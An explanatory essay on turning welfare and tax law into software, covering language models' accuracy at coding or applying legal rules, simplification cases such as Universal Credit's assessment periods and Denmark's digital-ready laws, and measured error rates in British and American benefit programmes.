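Comparing two programs can also reduce the lawyer's work. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares rival codings of the same law by the decisions they produce. If a rule has twenty yes-or-no conditions, a computer can run both versions on all 1,048,576 combinations and list the disagreements, so a lawyer has to settle only those. If there are none, the programs are equivalent for those conditions, though both may misread the law in the same way. Amounts of money have too many possible values to test them all, so the comparison has to either test selected boundary values or use software that analyzes whole ranges.

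### Language models as coders of law

If language models could code the law accurately, a government might worry less about how many rules it has. The first tests on benefit rules were discouraging. In a study completed in February 2025, researchers writing for Digital Government Hub gave GPT-4o the part of Georgia's SNAP manual on who must register for work. A short prompt produced code that gave incorrect results, and a detailed prompt produced partly correct code. A third approach, which went through a summary and an outline, produced a program that did not run. The researchers had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the code by reading it and trying it.

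GPT-4o did much better at filling in a prepared list of rules. From memory, it got every income and asset limit wrong in the three states tested, but it filled in nearly everything correctly when it could search the policy manuals. It failed mainly at combining the rules, and there is more to combine as a programme adds conditions.

Graus had GPT-5.1, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, write versions of the Dutch permit models. On average, these matched the official model on 51–53% of test scenarios. A generated model could look very similar to the official one and still give different answers, so inspectors who mainly read code may miss the differences.

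Newer models are far better. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, asked models to turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs, then ran the programs on returns that accountants had prepared. The table gives the share of returns that the programs got entirely correct.

| Model | Model works out the return itself | Program written in one pass | Program revised after failing test cases |
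|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% |

Every model in the table scored higher when it wrote a program than when it worked out each return directly, even though web search raised GPT-6's direct score to 66%. Feedback from test cases then removed most of the remaining mistakes. Han and colleagues' own method, which rewrites only the line that failed, did as well as ordinary revision with GPT-6 and worse with the other three models.

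The result is impressive, since the program runs to more than 10,000 lines and the American tax agency spent $16 million and over two years on its own filing system. But tax forms are unusually well suited to this task. Officials have already interpreted the statute and broken it into numbered lines, each with instructions for the public. To learn from their mistakes, the models also needed correct returns from existing software, which would not exist for a new benefit. The final test had 51 returns, so even a program that got them all right could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 6%.

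Bae's results suggest another reason for caution: a published accuracy figure may partly measure agreement with whoever grades the code. Four language models coded the Korean rules, each working from different selections of the law. Supplying the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the code against Bae's own reading than against the companies' records, though part of this difference follows from how Bae built the comparison. Figures for how often code is grammatically valid are even weaker evidence of accuracy, because valid code can be legally wrong. *Closing the Loop* cites a study in which GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala 88.8% of the time.

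For now, language models make it easier to write and update complicated code, but the people who supply the test cases still have to understand the law. Their work grows with the number of thresholds and nested exceptions in it.

### Putting written rules around a language model

An office could instead let a language model apply the law directly to each case. In June 2026, the best model was right 71.7% of the time on questions about SNAP, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). Vals AI has since retired the test because models' scores had levelled off near the top.

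In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report testing Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 on an invented spacecraft certification law that contained exceptions to exceptions. The model answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. The researchers then ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. A prompt that warned it about the problem fixed three of the seven cases but made it wrongly approve 20 others. On a simpler set of rules about English-language requirements, frontier models got all 43 cases right.

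By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Current models are stronger still, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The unannounced change matters more for oversight, because an office that tested the model in March would have had no notice that its decisions had changed.

Simpson and colleagues propose that a model help write the rules once and an ordinary program then apply them to every case. Their company sells such a system. Its perfect score on 225 test cases shows only that it followed the rules its makers had encoded. The basic argument is still sound, because a fixed set of rules gives the same results until somebody edits it.

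*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a way to divide the work between a language model and written rules. The model reads a document and proposes facts, such as whether a contract names someone with authority to sign it. It must quote the passage that supports each fact, and the software checks that the quotation appears in the document. Written rules then determine whether to accept the fact and what follows from it. The check catches invented quotations, but the model can still misunderstand a real passage.

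Handschuh and colleagues also planted faults in sets of rules. Conventional software that analyses rules without running them was better than language models at finding structural faults. It found all of them, while language models reviewing sets of 64 rules noticed only two or three out of every ten rules that could never apply.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used written rules to check the explanations that CalFresh offices send to applicants. A language model translated the regulations and each explanation into logic, and a program called a solver checked them for contradictions. The researchers also made a false version of each of 50 appeal cases by reversing the decision and keeping the explanation. The system correctly classified about 98% of the cases they report. It was much worse at identifying which rule an explanation had broken, especially for income, where it scored 0.51 out of 1,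 compared with 0.83 for citizenship. Reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system catches subtler mistakes. The system also doesn't check the facts, so an explanation can pass even if the office has the applicant's income wrong.

Some proposals use probabilities in place of strict rules. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, suggests having experts draw a network showing how facts such as employment and residence bear on eligibility, then using it to question a language model whose answers are inconsistent. This is only a proposed design so far, and Leonelli calls the translation between language and probabilities an open problem.

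### When the law changes and the software does not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or job-search tasks. Its software could suspend a payment, then cancel it if the person did not get back in touch in time. In 2022 the law changed so that someone had to consider the person's circumstances and decide whether cancellation was right, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. In a 2025 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that 964 people lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

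The old software could have passed every test its designers had written, because the tests would have reflected the old law. The agencies needed a record linking each automated decision to the provision that authorised it, so that amending a provision would flag the code that depended on it. Catala's layout would help with this, but the new law required judgement that no programming language can provide, so the agencies had to stop the automatic cancellations and give the decision to a person.

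The case partly supports the claim about simple rules, because automatic cancellation was much easier to defend while the law left no choice. But legislators had a good reason for adding discretion, since people may miss a deadline because they are ill or homeless. Keeping the simpler law would have made the software lawful and left those people without money.

### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Denmark tries to prevent such mismatches by writing laws that computers can apply. Its political parties agreed on this in early 2018, and since that July ministries have had to assess new bills against seven principles. Rules should be simple and clear, and communication with the public should be digital. The law should allow automatic processing where suitable, which usually means using objective criteria. Authorities should share definitions and reuse each other's data, handle data safely, use common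 public IT systems, and design the rules to prevent fraud and error.

The principles still allow discretion, and Danish guidance accepts that some decisions need an official's judgement to protect people's rights. The main innovation is that ministries have to think about administration while they can still change the bill. That could save a lot of oversight work. If two laws define "household" differently, it is far easier to change one definition than to write and test software that handles both.

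There is little published evidence on whether programmes under the new laws make fewer mistakes. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because nobody enacts both a digital-ready and an ordinary version of the same law. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that most related work in other countries, including Australian efforts to publish rules as code, is still at the pilot stage.

The organisation researchers Lise Justesen and Ursula Plesner have questioned replacing caseworkers' judgement with criteria that a machine can process. For example, lawmakers might base a rule on the number of days someone has worked because a register contains it, when they need to know whether that person can support themselves. The code would be easy to verify even though it measured the wrong thing.

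A law with fifty conditions can also satisfy the demand for objective criteria, as long as each condition has a field in a database. Denmark's first principle is meant to prevent this, but ministries can more easily show that a rule is objective than that it is simple enough.

### Universal Credit's fixed month

Universal Credit took a different route to simplicity, replacing six benefits with one monthly payment (Bennett, Currie and Podoletz, 2024, *Universal Credit*). Under the old tax credits, claimants reported changes in their own earnings, which often left large differences at the end of the year. Universal Credit takes earnings figures from the payroll data that employers send to the tax office. Claimants deal with one department, and designers expected one set of regulations to make the calculation simpler.

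Universal Credit is simpler than the six separate systems it merged, but it is still a complicated means test because the government must establish each claimant's earnings, rent and household.

To automate the calculation, the designers gave each claimant a fixed monthly assessment period based on the date of the claim. Someone who applied on 25 March has periods that run from the 25th of one month to the 24th of the next. The software adds up the wages paid within each period. The rule is simple, objective and easy to test.

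It went wrong for people whose payday was close to the boundary. Suppose this claimant's employer pays wages on the 25th, but 25 October is a Sunday, so the money arrives on Friday the 23rd. The period from 25 September to 24 October then contains two months' wages, and the next period contains none.

This can cost the claimant money as well as making payments uneven. Some claimants can earn a certain amount each month before their award falls. Suppose that amount is £400, each further pound of wages reduces the award by 55p, and the claimant earns £1,200 a month. Normally the award falls by £440 a month, or £880 over two months. If both months' wages are counted in one period, it falls by £1,100 in the first month and nothing in the second. The claimant is £220 worse off on the same wages, because the £400 allowance for the month without wages goes unused.

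Four single mothers in this position, including Danielle Johnson, took the department to court. The department defended the fixed period partly as a clear rule suited to automation. In 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed with the department that its regulations counted wages when they arrived, so the software was applying them correctly, but ruled that it was irrational not to have made an exception for these claimants. Later that year the government changed the regulations so that officials could move a monthly wage into a different period.

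A second dispute concerned Sharon Pantellerisco, who was paid every four weeks. Universal Credit exempts people from the benefit cap, a limit on total benefits, if they earn enough in an assessment period. Most of Pantellerisco's assessment periods included only four weeks' wages, which was too little for the exemption, though she would have qualified if the same earnings had been paid monthly. The High Court found this irrational too, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the government in 2021. An inspector now has to know that the law adjusts for one kind of payday problem but not this one.

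Part of the wider burden has moved to claimants. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 44 people on Universal Credit in 2022 and 2023. Those who also worked described losing time, income and peace of mind because of the payment system, and some had gone into debt. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but a test of the code would not reveal them at all. Griffiths (2021) writes in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* that the rigid digital design may also limit later reforms. If so, ministers would find it difficult to change a rule that was originally adopted because it was convenient for programmers.

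### Whether simple rules stay simple

The payday problem came from a simplification. A strict boundary is easy to code, but some people will fall on the wrong side of it in ways that seem unfair, and they will ask for an exception. If lawmakers grant it, testers have more cases to check. An independent exception may need only a couple of tests, but one that modifies another exception can require testing every combination of the two.

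Universal payments also need rules for special cases. The State Pension normally rises every year, including for British pensioners who live in the United States, but not for those in Canada or Australia. A basic income would need rules about people who spend part of the year abroad, and probably about prisoners. A child payment needs rules about children who split their time between two homes.

Still, dropping the means test removes whole families of exceptions. Wages do not affect a universal payment, so it does not matter whether an employer pays on a Friday or a Sunday, and no earnings threshold has to be adjusted for four-week pay. This is a stronger argument for universality than a shorter first version of the program, because courts and legislators are likely to add such exceptions later. The exceptions that remain mostly concern identity, residence and family, and a means-tested benefit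 needs those too.

A government could keep the main rule simple by refusing exceptions and helping people with unusual cases through a separate hardship fund. The main program would stay easy to test, but the fund's officials would need discretion, and inspectors would have to review their judgements.

Moving to a simpler system also creates new rules. Universal Credit began in 2013, but at the time of Bennett and colleagues' study the government did not expect to finish moving people off one of the old benefits until the end of 2028. Until the move is finished, the government has to maintain both systems and the rules for moving between them.

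The Korean company rules show how long such provisions can last. In 2015 the government replaced several tests of a company's size with simpler ones based mainly on revenue. It let companies that would lose their status keep it until 31 March 2018. Lawyers still disagree about whether those companies could then claim a further three-year grace period. The answer affected the result in 189 of the company-years Bae examined, and in 130 of those the company's own report fitted Bae's reading. The temporary provision is still printed at the foot of the current decree, so anyone coding the rule has to work out whether it applies.

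## Checking the facts about each person

A correctly coded rule still produces wrong payments when it is given wrong facts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid about £9.9 billion in benefits in the year to March 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) attributes about £8.8 billion of this to claimants who gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, whether dishonestly or by mistake. Officials and their computer systems caused the other £1.1 billion. Software that applied every rule perfectly would therefore prevent at most about a ninth of the overpayments, unless it also made the information about claimants more accurate.

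### Why income, savings and households are hard to check

An office can check a date of birth once and rely on it for life. Income, savings and household membership keep changing, and the office often learns of a change only if the claimant reports it. The claimant may forget, not realise the change matters, or prefer not to report it.

Wages are the easiest of these to check because employers report them. Nobody sends DWP comparable figures for self-employed people, who report their own income each month. Undeclared self-employment accounts for most of the earnings fraud that DWP finds in Universal Credit. Reviewers look for hidden earnings in claimants' bank statements, so even a careful audit can miss cash that never reaches a bank. DWP expects this gap to be small, partly because many cash businesses began taking cards and bank transfers during the pandemic.

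A record of someone's savings can become wrong without the person doing anything. Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners, ignores the first £10,000 of savings and treats each further £500, or part of £500, as £1 of weekly income. Suppose a pensioner starts a claim with £11,000, which counts as £2 a week. If interest and unspent pension raise the balance to £12,900, it counts as £6 a week, and a pensioner who doesn't report the increase receives £4 a week too much. To find this overpayment of about £200 a year, an inspector needs the balance of every account. In practice, more than half of the overpaid Pension Credit claims were wrong by less than £10 a week.

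Households are harder still to check, because Universal Credit assesses couples together and officials have to know whether two people who share a home are a couple. No register records this, so officials ask how the pair divide money and chores and how they present themselves to others. Two honest people may be unsure how to answer. Somebody has to use judgement to decide on the yes or no that the program stores.

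### What British reviewers found

For its 2026 statistics, DWP drew random samples each month from the claims being paid on six benefits, which make up 91% of its benefit spending. Each claimant interview took between half an hour and two hours. To see how much chance might have affected the results, analysts had a computer draw 4,000 new samples from the original one, with repeats allowed, and calculated the error rate in each. The middle 95% of those results gives the likely range, which is 3.0% to 3.5% for overpayments across all benefits.

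The exercise takes about 151 full-time staff. If each works 1,600 hours a year, they spend more than 18 hours on each claim reviewed, including time for analysis.

| Benefit | Means-tested | Overpaid, % of spending | Underpaid, % of spending | Wrong claims per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension Credit | Yes | 10.0 | 1.3 | 37 |
| Universal Credit | Yes | 8.5 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Housing Benefit | Yes | 6.2 | 0.3 | 18 |
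| Personal Independence Payment (PIP) | No | 2.3 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Disability Living Allowance | No | 0.9 | 2.3 | 9 |
| State Pension | No | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7 |

Disability Living Allowance is an older disability benefit now open to new claims only for children. The rates for Housing Benefit and Disability Living Allowance combine new reviews of some groups with older reviews of others.

The three means-tested benefits have the highest overpayment rates, and most of the main causes are facts that are hard to check. Fraud accounts for about four-fifths of the money overpaid in Universal Credit, and undeclared earnings, partners and savings make up more than 60% of that fraud. Undeclared savings cause over 40% of Housing Benefit overpayments. In PIP, which has no means test, more than 70% of the overpaid money goes to people who have not reported that their condition has improved.

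The National Audit Office examines the government's accounts for Parliament. Its head, Gareth Davies, has to state whether DWP spent its money as Parliament intended. In July 2026 he gave a "qualified" opinion, meaning he could not approve all the spending. DWP's accounts had then been qualified because of fraud and error for 38 consecutive years. Davies exempted the State Pension because he judged its £620 million of wrong payments immaterial beside its total spending of about £146 billion.

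In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), Davies also concludes that getting fraud and error below 1% would be "unfeasible under the current benefits system". Parliament has aimed many benefits at particular needs and circumstances, so DWP depends on claimants for accurate and up-to-date information. Davies thinks a rate below 1% would probably require either a fundamental redesign or much more intensive and costly checks. This strongly supports the idea that the rules themselves limit how accurate an administrator can be, and it comes from an auditor who is not arguing for universal payments.

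Davies is considering a higher threshold than the 1% the office has used until now. If it rises, DWP could eventually receive a clean opinion while making more errors than the old standard allowed.

### Whether different recipients explain the gap

The State Pension and Universal Credit serve very different people. Pensioners rarely change jobs, and few have young children. The gap between 0.2% and 8.5% could therefore reflect the recipients' lives as much as the rules.

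A fairer comparison is between benefits for people of pension age. The overpayment rate is 0.2% for the State Pension and 10.0% for Pension Credit. Attendance Allowance, which helps people who need care because of a disability, whatever their income, had a rate of 2.2% when DWP last measured it, in 2020–21. Pension Credit recipients are poorer than other pensioners, so the groups still differ. But most Pension Credit recipients also receive the State Pension, so DWP can pay the same person one benefit correctly and the other incorrectly. The benefits' different eligibility conditions probably explain much more of this gap than any differences between the people who receive them.

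The United States has a similar pair of programmes under one agency. The Social Security Administration pays retired and disabled workers an insurance benefit based on their earnings records. It also runs Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested payment for people who are old, blind or disabled. Single recipients can generally have no more than $2,000 in countable savings. For years, the agency's reviews have found overpayments of less than 1% of spending in the insurance programme and several percent or more in Supplemental Security Income, where unreported bank balances and wages are among the main causes. However, the two programmes' recipients differ, and the insurance programme also needs accurate earnings records that go back decades.

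American school meals allow a closer comparison, because one programme feeds children under both kinds of rule. In an ordinary school, a child gets free or reduced-price meals if the family's income is low enough. Parents can apply and state their income, or the school district can match the child to a record showing that the family already receives other help, such as food assistance. This matching is called direct certification.

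Under the Community Eligibility Provision, a school in a poorer area gives free meals to every child and collects no applications. The federal government still pays the school according to need. It takes the percentage of pupils existing records identify as poor, multiplies it by 1.6, and pays its highest rate for the resulting percentage of meals. If records identify half the pupils, the school gets the highest rate for 80% of its meals and a much lower rate for the rest.

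In *Third Access, Participation, Eligibility, and Certification Study (APEC-III) Final Report*, Milfort, Taylor and colleagues (2021) measured errors under both rules in the 2017–18 school year. In schools that tested family income, they compared the district's decision about each child with direct certification records or with an interview in which they asked the family for proof of income. They estimated that 20.0% of the children who had applied or been matched were in the wrong category. The error rate in schools using the Community Eligibility Provision was 2.7%.

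Ending the applications removed two sources of mistakes. In the income-testing schools, district staff made errors in 10.0% of cases and families made errors in 12.0%, and some cases had both. More than half of the families' errors involved income.

The two headline rates measure different things, though. In an income-testing school, an error means a child is in the wrong category. A school that feeds everyone has no such categories, so the researchers checked the records behind its payment rate instead. The share of federal lunch payments affected by eligibility errors is a more comparable measure. The study's totals imply that this share was about 2.4% for schools using the provision and 8.3% elsewhere. That makes the error rate about three and a half times as high in income-testing schools, rather than the seven and a half times suggested by the headline figures.

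Some of the remaining gap may come from better data. The USDA's *Third Access, Participation, Eligibility, And Certification Study (APEC-III), SY 2017-18* reports that error rates were much lower for children whom districts matched through records than for those who applied. A government could therefore reduce errors by using more records while keeping the means test. The Community Eligibility Provision also relies on means tests that other offices carry out. If a food assistance office gets a family's income wrong, the mistake can change the school's payment without appearing in the school's error rate. Schools choose whether to join, and those that do are poorer, so more of their pupils would have qualified for free meals anyway.

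The estimate for income-testing schools has its own weakness, because only 31% of the sampled households completed the survey. Many parents said their school had told them the survey was probably a fraud. The researchers adjusted for known differences between families who answered and those who didn't, but could not adjust for reluctance to reveal income. If families with something to hide were less likely to take part, the true error rate is above 20%.

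Schools that feed everyone still have to count meals, because the federal government pays for each one. Across both kinds of school, counting and transcription errors led to about $204 million in wrong payments for lunches, although 87% of schools made no such errors.

The provision has grown considerably since the study, reaching more than 27 million students in 2025–26, according to FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation. The Department of Agriculture announced a fourth study, covering 2023–24, in the Federal Register (2021). Its results should help show whether the low error rate lasted as more schools joined. For now, the 2017–18 figures are good evidence that removing family applications makes eligibility errors rarer, but they don't distinguish the effect of feeding everyone from that of using better records.

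### What counts as an error

Universal payments have fewer errors partly by definition. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 residents are poor, and an office is supposed to pay £100 to each of them and nobody else. It pays 190 of the poor residents and, by mistake, 20 better-off ones. The overpayment rate is 9.5%, because £2,000 of the £21,000 it spends goes to the wrong people. If the government then pays everyone £100, the overpayment rate falls to zero, although £80,000 now goes to better-off residents. The ten poor residents the office missed also get their money.

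The government needs less oversight in this example because nobody has to find out who is poor or catch people who hide their income. DWP's estimate of State Pension fraud rounds to £0, largely because a pensioner gains nothing by hiding a job or a savings account. The lower error rate in this example doesn't show that the government spends its money better, however.

The number of documents reviewers request can also affect the fraud figures. DWP classifies a case as fraud on suspicion, without the proof a court would need. If a Universal Credit claimant doesn't send in a bank statement, DWP stops the claim and may record the whole award as fraudulent. Analysts recheck these cases four months later and reclassify some of them. State Pension reviews don't require bank statements, so pensioners have fewer ways to fail a review.

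This effect is probably small. DWP recently began removing assumed fraud from its estimate when someone returns to Universal Credit and supplies the missing evidence. This reduced the previous year's estimate by £130 million, when total Universal Credit overpayments were more than £6 billion.

Definitions matter more for underpayments. Suppose someone's disability gets worse, which would qualify them for a higher PIP award, but they don't tell DWP. Until 2024, DWP counted the missing money as an underpayment. It now reports this money separately as "unfulfilled eligibility", on the grounds that the law gives people no right to the increase until they report the change. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) puts the total at £3.7 billion, about three times the £1.2 billion that DWP still counts as underpaid. Unfulfilled eligibility is 3.3% of spending for PIP and 8.5%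 for Disability Living Allowance, but rounds to zero for the State Pension.

DWP's main overpayment figures for disability benefits also leave out excess payments to claimants whose condition improved so gradually that they could not reasonably have known when to report it. DWP reports these payments in a footnote. For PIP, they came to £1.03 billion, or 3.6% of spending, compared with 2.3% in the main figure.

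Adding up DWP's published amounts in two other ways changes how the benefits compare. The first column of figures below includes only official errors, both overpayments and underpayments. The second includes every measured difference between what people received and what their circumstances called for, whoever was responsible.

| Benefit | Official error, % of spending | All measured differences, % of spending |
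|---|---|---|
| Pension Credit | 3.3 | 13.6 |
| Universal Credit | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Housing Benefit | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| PIP | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Disability Living Allowance | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| State Pension | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Universal Credit's overpayment rate is more than forty times the State Pension's, but its official error is about four times as high. Most of the State Pension's advantage therefore comes from relying so little on what claimants report, and only a small part from better work by officials.

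When all the differences count, PIP is almost level with Universal Credit on accuracy, and Disability Living Allowance is worse. Keeping up with changes in someone's disability seems to be about as hard as keeping up with their income. PIP looks far more accurate than Universal Credit on the main overpayment figures, which suggests that means tests cause most of the difficulty. But if a payment still depends on health, dropping its means test will save less checking than those figures suggest.

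These totals are approximate. The Universal Credit figure would be about 0.8 percentage points higher if it included DWP's estimate for the health assessments that reviewers do not re-examine. The official error column is probably too low, because when a claim's errors add up to more than the total overpayment, DWP counts fraud first and official error last. The National Audit Office also disputes some of DWP's classifications. If a claimant fails to declare income from another DWP benefit, DWP may treat this as the claimant's error, even though its own records show the payment. Across the benefits measured in 2026, DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million because it had not taken income from other benefits into account.

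### Low official error and frequent PIP appeals

PIP's official error rate is almost as low as the State Pension's, yet claimants who challenge PIP decisions often win. Independent tribunals decided 67% of the PIP appeals that reached a hearing between April and June 2026 in the claimant's favour, compared with 45% for Universal Credit, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Tribunals received 46,000 social security and child support appeals in those three months, and about 27,000 of them (59%) were about PIP. They took an average of 37 weeks to deal with such appeals across all benefits.

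The 67% can't be applied to all PIP decisions, because most people never reach a hearing and those who do tend to have stronger cases. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* statistics show that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions at a hearing. DWP also conceded 20% of appeals against initial decisions before they reached a hearing. Some people with wrong decisions probably never appealed, so the 3% can't be taken as the full error rate either.

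DWP's accuracy reviews would miss many of these cases because they exclude refused claims. They also drop some of the claims most likely to be in dispute. DWP dropped 146 sampled PIP claims from its reviews because of recent or planned activity, a category that includes appeals as well as routine award reviews.

A tribunal can also reach a different result without finding that the official broke a rule, because it hears from the claimant directly and may take a different view of how far a condition limits that person's daily life. DWP's reviewers check whether the award was correct for the needs the claimant declared. An AI assessor could therefore score well in DWP's reviews and still make decisions that tribunals regularly overturn. To judge such a system, an inspector would need assessors to decide a random sample of claims afresh, including refused ones.

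### What a universal payment still has to establish

The State Pension is the nearest British example of a universal payment to a large group of adults, yet about 7 in 100 claims are wrong, compared with 4 in 100 for PIP. Five of the seven are underpaid and two are overpaid. Most of the errors are small relative to the pension, so they come to only about 0.4% of spending. Until 2021–22, reviewers checked DWP's own records without contacting pensioners. Full reviews then revealed kinds of error that the records had not shown.

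Mistakes in National Insurance records are the largest cause of underpayment. From 1978 to 2010, a scheme called Home Responsibilities Protection reduced the number of qualifying years required for people who stayed at home to care for someone. The tax authority failed to record some of those years of care, so some carers, now retired, receive too little. These gaps account for about 60% of the money underpaid because of faulty contribution records. A pensioner would struggle to notice such an error because it may concern a year four decades ago. A flat payment to all residents would avoid the problem because it would not depend on past contributions.

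The State Pension is also easier to check than a universal payment limited to residents would be, because British pensioners can collect it anywhere in the world. Pension Credit requires people to live in Great Britain and usually stops if they spend more than four weeks abroad. Undeclared savings and overlong absences together cause more than half of Pension Credit overpayments. Abolishing the means test would eliminate the savings errors, but any payment limited to residents would still have errors from absences. A basic income for everyone living in Britain would therefore probably have a higher error rate than the State Pension.

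De Wispelaere and Stirton point out that even a basic income needs an office that can find everyone entitled to it and pay them. To keep its register accurate, that office has to check that each person is who they say they are, lives in the country, is still alive and is listed only once.

Residence is likely to be the hardest of these facts to establish. A law could define a resident as someone who spends at least 183 nights a year in the country. The rule is simple, but few people record where they spend each night, and someone who plans to return in May might not come back until September. Border records can help if they are complete. If they show a departure but not the return, a family that took a short holiday can look as though it has emigrated. The British tax authority has wrongly stopped Child Benefit because of this mistake.

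DWP has to check that State Pension recipients who live abroad are still alive. It exchanges death records with eight places, including Australia, Germany and the United States. Elsewhere, it relies on a paper form that the pensioner must sign in front of a witness and return. If the form doesn't arrive within 16 weeks, DWP suspends the pension and sends another form. After a further 16 weeks without a reply, it ends the payments. A shorter deadline would reduce payments made after death, but would also cut off more living people who were ill or had moved house. DWP's estimate of how much it overpays after deaths abroad still relies on data from 2004. A payment limited to residents would mostly need domestic death records, which are much easier to obtain.

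Identity fraud would also continue without a means test, because criminals could still invent people or claim in someone else's name. An office that asks claimants fewer questions has fewer chances to notice. Universal Credit reviewers look at bank statements, rent and earnings, so an invented person has to be convincing in many respects. A universal payment would need stronger identity checks at the start to compensate.

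Software is well suited to finding duplicate records, but acting on its results automatically would be risky. Suppose a register of 55 million adults contains one duplicate for every 1,000 records, or 55,000 duplicates. A matching program finds 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the genuine records, perhaps because a father and son share a name and an address. It would flag 54,450 duplicates and 54,945 genuine records, so about half of its flags would be wrong even though its error rates look very low.

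If staff spent half an hour checking each flagged record, the whole list would take about 55,000 hours, or a year's work for 34 people. Without those checks, the office would stop payments to nearly 55,000 people who were entitled to them.

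## Moving the income test into the tax system

A government can pay everyone the same amount and raise income tax on better-off people so that they gain less. The tax office then checks incomes instead of the benefit office, which saves work overall only if the tax office can do this more easily.

### Two ways to the same net income

Suppose one government pays each person 100 a month minus 20% of whatever they earn, so the payment reaches zero at a monthly income of 500. A second government pays everyone 100 a month and charges an extra 20% tax on the first 500 of monthly income, so nobody pays more than 100 in extra tax.

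| Monthly income | Means-tested payment | Universal payment | Extra tax | Net gain under either system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Someone earning less than 500 also keeps 80% of any extra earnings in both cases, before other taxes. For these four people, the first government pays out 160. The second pays out 400 and collects 240, so its net cost is also 160.

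A negative income tax is a third way to get this result. The tax office does the subtraction itself, sending 60 to the person who earns 200 and nothing to the people who earn 500 or more. Santens points out that a universal basic income and a negative income tax with the same withdrawal rate produce identical net gains and losses. The Adam Smith Institute gives a British example that would replace Universal Credit with £60 a week for each adult and £100 for each child, reduced by 35p for every pound of income. A single adult without children would receive nothing once their income reached about £171 a week.

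The three designs require different work from the offices that run them.

| | Means-tested payment | Negative income tax | Universal payment with extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose income the government needs | Everyone who claims | Everyone, including people too poor to owe tax | Everyone who owes tax |
| When it needs the figure | Before each payment | Before each payment | When it collects the tax |
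| What it may have to recover | Overpaid benefit | Overpaid benefit | Unpaid tax |
| Monthly transactions for the four people | 2 payments of different amounts | 2 payments of different amounts | 4 equal payments and 3 tax deductions |

The universal payment involves the most transactions, but it may need the fewest new decisions. If employers already deduct tax from the three earners, the extra 20% only changes the size of that deduction. The universal payment also adjusts faster when someone loses a job, because the 100 still arrives and the extra tax stops with the wages. Under a means test, the person has to apply and prove that the wages have stopped. A negative income tax that relied on last year's tax return could pay many months late.

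The net results match only if both systems measure income over the same period. Someone who earns 1,000 a month for half the year and nothing for the other half would receive 600 over the year under a monthly means test. An annual tax would count 6,000 of income, an average of 500 a month, so the same person would receive 1,200 and owe 1,200 in extra tax. The results also differ if the means test counts a couple's joint income but the tax treats each partner separately, as British income tax generally does.

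Both systems also need accurate income data. If the person who earns 200 hides all of it, the first government overpays 40 in benefit and the second loses 40 in tax. The loss is the same, but only the first government's benefit statistics include it. An auditor who compares a means-tested benefit with a universal payment should therefore count any unpaid tax that would have funded the universal payment as part of that payment's errors. Otherwise, the universal payment's error rate will look low partly because some of the errors are in another department's accounts.

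### What employers and banks report

Tax offices can check many incomes cheaply because employers report wages and banks report interest directly to them. Employers also usually deduct the tax before paying wages. Software can compare these reports with a tax return, or fill in the return in advance so that the taxpayer only has to correct it. One employer's report can cover thousands of people, and the employer has little reason to understate wages because deducting them lowers its own taxable profit.

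People report their income much more accurately when someone else also reports it to the tax agency. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that in 2014–2016 people misreported only 1% of wages and other income with thorough reporting and tax deducted at source, compared with 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as the profits of many small businesses, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*. Income that nobody else reports accounted for $179 billion of the $381 billion in tax that individuals were projected to have underreported in 2022, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The IRS bases these projections largely on its audits from 2014–2016, so they may not reflect more recent changes in how people earn money.

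Wages and business profits fall under the same income tax, so most of this gap probably comes from the data rather than the tax rates or thresholds. Profits are also harder to define, because somebody has to decide which costs count. A flat 20% tax on all income would be simple, but it would not help the IRS find a builder's unreported cash income.

Means tests can also use good data. Universal Credit already draws on employers' payroll reports, and its remaining errors mostly involve facts those reports don't include. Moving the same test to the tax office would leave most of these errors in place. Assessing income through the tax system is more accurate largely because income tax usually doesn't depend on savings balances and often doesn't depend on partners. A government could gain some of that accuracy by removing the savings and partner rules from the means test.

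Sharing data is also harder when programmes use different definitions. In *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, the law professors Gabriel Scheffler, Ariel Jurow Kleiman and Andrew Hammond report on 28 interviews with people who had promoted or worked on automatic enrolment in American benefits. Interviewees said that differing eligibility rules often made one programme's data useless to another, and that some facts, such as monthly income, might not reach any agency.

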